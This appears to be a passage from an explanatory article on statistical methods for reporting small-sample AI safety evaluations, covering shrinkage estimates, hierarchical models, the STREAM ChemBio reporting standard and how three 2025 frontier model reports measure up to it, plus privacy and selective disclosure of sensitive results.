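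Filling in state averages may be good enough for some purposes. *Weather forecasts become more important for reducing mortality as the climate warms* used them for counties that WONDER had suppressed, then repeated the analysis with complete counts from CDC's restricted database and got comparable results. That study looked for a relationship across the whole country, where errors in individual counties matter less than they do on a county map.

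### How shrinkage works

The blended estimates above are an example of shrinkage, which moves a noisy estimate towards the average of similar groups. Publishers can use it when no counts are hidden but some samples are small. In its simplest form,

new estimate = w · (group's own rate) + (1 − w) · (average rate)

w = σ² / (σ² + d)

where σ² is the variance of the true rates between groups and d is the variance that chance adds to this group's measured rate. A small sample has a large d, so its own result gets little weight.

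Suppose a model's true failure rates for different kinds of request average 10%, with a standard deviation of five percentage points. Then σ² is 0.05², or 0.0025. With 20 prompts, d is about 0.1 × 0.9 / 20, or 0.0045, so w is about 0.36.

| Kind of request | Failures / prompts | Measured rate | Weight on own result | Estimate after shrinkage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing | 3 / 20 | 15% | 0.36 | 11.8% |
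| Forgery | 30 / 200 | 15% | 0.85 | 14.2% |
| Harassment | 6 / 20 | 30% | 0.36 | 17.1% |

Phishing and forgery have the same measured rate, but the phishing estimate moves much further because it is based on fewer prompts. If the assumptions are right, the phishing estimate's typical error falls from 6.7 to 4.0 points.

Nobody knows the average or the spread of the true rates beforehand, so a hierarchical model estimates them from all the groups at once, along with each group's own rate. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock et al., 2025) presents software from the UK AI Security Institute that does this for AI evaluations, including those with fewer than 20 data points.

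Luettgau and colleagues also object to treating a score just below a safety limit as harmless and one just above it as dangerous. If a model completes 12 of 50 dangerous tasks, its score of 24% is below a 25% limit. But if every true rate was equally likely before the test, there is about a 48% chance that the true rate is above the limit. A developer could publish that probability instead of stating only whether the score is above or below the limit.

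### Shrinkage in AI evaluation

AI evaluators will probably keep working with small samples, because good test questions are expensive. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* describes FrontierMath as having about 300 problems in 23 categories, some of which have fewer than three.

Evaluators also end up with small samples when they divide people into groups. In *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups*, Herlihy, Truong and colleagues (2024) studied a system that predicts which diabetes patients will soon return to hospital. Of 5,000 patients in a test sample, 2,689 were women and 620 were women over 80, but only six were Hispanic women over 80. Evaluators usually drop such groups or merge them into "other".

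Herlihy and colleagues repeatedly drew samples of 5,000 from nearly 74,000 hospital admissions and checked the estimates against the full set. Three forms of shrinkage were substantially more accurate than separate averages for each group, especially for groups of 25 or fewer. Their own regression method, one of the three, also gave reliable confidence intervals that were up to 20% narrower. Even so, they could not detect any differences between groups in how often the system missed patients who did return, and they warn that the samples were too small to take this as evidence of equal treatment.

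Shrinkage does not always improve estimates much. Kawano, Li and Parker (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation*, estimated the accuracy of Microsoft's phi-4 model on 34 types of task from a tenth of the questions, about 27 for each type. They had phi-4's results on all 9,324 questions, so they could compare the estimates with its actual accuracy. Simple averages had a typical error of 8.2 percentage points, and shrinking them towards a common average barely reduced that error.

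The error fell to 5.9 points when the researchers also used how hard each question had been for earlier models and how the task types were grouped into benchmarks. Getting the same improvement from simple averages would have taken almost twice as many questions. But the difficulty figures came from thousands of earlier models' results, and a developer with a new, private safety test wouldn't have comparable data. Weaker information, such as one earlier model's answers, reduced the error only to about seven points, and using those answers without adjustment made the error larger than using no extra information.

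In a second dataset, of users' satisfaction ratings, smoothing narrowed the intervals from 15 points to seven, on a 100-point scale, for the quarter of groups with the least precise results. The best version of the model depended on what other information it used, so Kawano and colleagues recommend testing several versions before relying on one.

They also used these ratings to show that larger samples don't correct biased selection. When they made responses that users had rejected about twice as likely to be sampled, the estimates stayed wrong however many ratings they added, while the intervals narrowed and missed the truth more often. A developer that reviews mostly flagged conversations has the same problem if it treats them as typical.

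Hierarchical models are also useful when testers deliberately use different numbers of trials for different questions. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) describes a method that stops repeating a question once the model's behaviour on it looks consistent, and uses the remaining trials on uncertain questions. A minimum-sample rule applied to each question would hide the clearest results, because the questions with consistent behaviour would have the fewest trials.

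### When a group really is different

The harassment result in the table above shows the main drawback of shrinkage. If the model's true failure rate on harassment is 30%, the test measured it exactly, and the published estimate of 17.1% is far too low. The 95% interval after shrinkage would run from about 9% to 25% and exclude the true rate, while the ordinary Wilson interval, from 15% to 52%, would include it.

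Herlihy and colleagues acknowledge this trade-off. Their estimates are more accurate on average because they are biased, and the researchers needed a special method to get valid intervals. In a safety report, the most biased estimates are often for the groups that matter most, since a dangerous weakness is by definition far from the average. With 200 harassment prompts, the estimate would be about 27%, so more testing largely solves the problem where the developer can afford it.

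Until then, the developer should print the raw count beside the smoothed estimate. Readers who want the best overall guess can use the smoothed figure, and those looking for warning signs can see that six of 20 harassment prompts failed.

### The STREAM standard

Several of these remedies appear in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a standard for reporting tests of whether AI could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) developed it with advice from 23 experts in government, civil society, universities and AI companies. Its 28 criteria cover the threat, the test's design and grading, how the testers tried to get the model's best performance, the results, the human or other baseline, and the conclusions.

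For example, a developer must state how many questions it used and, if it left some out, how it chose the ones it kept. It must give a measure of uncertainty and the number of runs. It must report results under other important conditions, such as with the safeguards off, or state that it didn't test them. For full credit, it must also name the scores that would suggest a dangerous ability and say whether it chose them before or after the test.

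STREAM assesses how well a developer reports a test, so a bad test can still score well if the developer describes it fully. Because STREAM covers only the tests that appear in a report, a developer would lose no marks for leaving out an embarrassing one. A list of every test the developer ran would therefore be a useful addition.

### Three model reports from 2025

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applied the standard to the reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Some of the 28 criteria are alternatives, such as those for human and automated grading, so the comparison used 23. Eight of these were fully met by at least one report for at least one test, eight were met only in part, and seven were not met by any report.

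The results for single tests were worse. OpenAI at least partly met 11 of the 20 criteria that applied to one laboratory test, but only 8 of 22 for another. Anthropic's best was 11 of 23 and Google's was 5 of 19. No company gave a sample question or full details of how it had drawn out the model's abilities, or said what evidence would have changed its conclusion.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all used versions of the same virology test. Only Google gave labelled confidence intervals, but it omitted the scores of human experts, which the other two gave.

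The virology test also shows why an interval isn't enough. OpenAI reported that o3 and the earlier o1 both scored 59% when they had to choose one answer to each question. SecureBio, which created the test, used a harder format in which models had to find every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% to o1's 35%. Measuring the two 59% scores more precisely would not have revealed o3's improvement. OpenAI had disclosed its format, and SecureBio published the harder one, which it recommends, only after OpenAI's report came out.

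The comparison has some limits. The companies wrote their reports before STREAM existed, and all three researchers had helped create it. The researchers chose some of the most detailed reports available, so the rest of the industry was probably doing worse. To reduce the effect of personal judgment, two researchers assessed most tests independently, and the team invited the companies to challenge the results.

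### Has reporting improved?

Reed and colleagues had the impression that reports were becoming more detailed, but three reports from one spring can't establish a trend. Evaluators do have more advice than they did. In 2026 the International Network published its guidance, and NIST sought comments on a draft about benchmark testing. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), also published by NIST, argues for models that estimate each question's difficulty along with the AI's accuracy.

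Some researchers already follow this kind of advice. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), a trial of whether AI helps beginners with laboratory work, fitted models with and without pooling across its five tasks and chose between them by how well they predicted left-out data. In September 2026, Anthropic plotted each chemist's rating separately.

The broader evidence is less encouraging, since nearly all published results in the June 2026 survey by Reuel and colleagues still lacked basic details of the test. The survey covers both old and new results, so it doesn't rule out recent progress. The researchers designed their system to monitor reporting continuously, so it may eventually show a trend. Applying STREAM to the three companies' 2026 reports would be a quicker way to check for recent progress.

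### When to keep a figure hidden

Intervals and shrinkage don't protect privacy. A reader who knows that a test had 20 trials can work out from an interval of 5% to 36% that there were three failures, and anyone who knows the average and the weight can turn the phishing estimate of 11.8% back into 15%. If the three failures were instead patients with a rare disease in a small town, the health agency should still hide the count, combine it with others or add noise through differential privacy. It can say why the cell is blank and what share of cells it has hidden, as long as this doesn't let a reader recover the count.

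For dangerous information, ISED suggests giving different details to the public, to trusted bodies such as governments, and to the developer that has to fix the problem. It uses "selective disclosure" to mean withholding what could cause harm, whether or not the result is flattering. For example, evaluators can keep weapons questions secret but explain how they wrote and checked them. STREAM allows similar omissions without penalty if an independent body sees the missing details and provides a statement about them.

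Usually the developer can publish the number and withhold only the method. Sometimes the number is sensitive too, for instance if it shows that one safeguard fails far more often than the others. The developer could then commit to a publication date and withhold the number until engineers have fixed the safeguard.
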